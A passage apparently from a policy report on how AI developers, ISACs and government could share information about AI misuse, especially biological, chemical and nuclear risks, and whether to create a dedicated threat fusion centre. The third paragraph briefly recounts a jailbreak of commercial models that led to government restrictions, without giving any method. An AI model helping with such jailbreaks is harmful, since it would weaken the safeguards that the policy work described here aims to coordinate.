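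The IT-ISAC would lose influence to a new centre, but its argument is strong where attackers use AI against ordinary networks. A hospital needs to know how to stop an intruder, whether or not the intruder used a chatbot. A new centre might also add little to existing connections. If six developers each wanted to keep 20 ISACs informed, they would need 120 links, or only 26 through a hub. But the ISACs' national council, through which they already exchange threat reports, could serve as that hub. Meserole, too, told Congress that building on existing relationships would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions.

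In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where government and developers would combine what they know. She argues that cyberattacks are common and that organisations for sharing information about them are fairly well developed, but that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological misuse. Government information about who is seeking biological weapons is highly classified, so a developer may see a suspicious series of questions without knowing that they match a group's known plans.

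Hersman also cites the government's restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. A jailbreak prompted the restrictions, and Anthropic disputed this reason for them, describing the jailbreak as narrow. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game", in which the two sides made up rules without a shared set of facts. If both sides had already examined the jailbreak at a shared centre, they might have agreed on how serious it was before the government acted, but the centre could not have resolved how much risk to accept. The dispute also damaged the trust that a new centre would need.

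The case for a dedicated centre is therefore strongest for biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, which ISACs were not built to handle. The centre could be small, but it would need staff with security clearances who can read developers' reports and turn classified knowledge into warnings developers can use, much as NNSA did when it wrote its nuclear indicators for Anthropic. Reports about attacks on hospitals and banks could keep going to the ISACs that serve them.

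The Forum's members already exchange reports about these weapons risks, so a centre could start by asking for copies with company names removed. Officials would then see whether several developers had the same problem. Members might write more cautiously once they knew the government was reading, and the centre would have to promise not to pass the reports to regulators.
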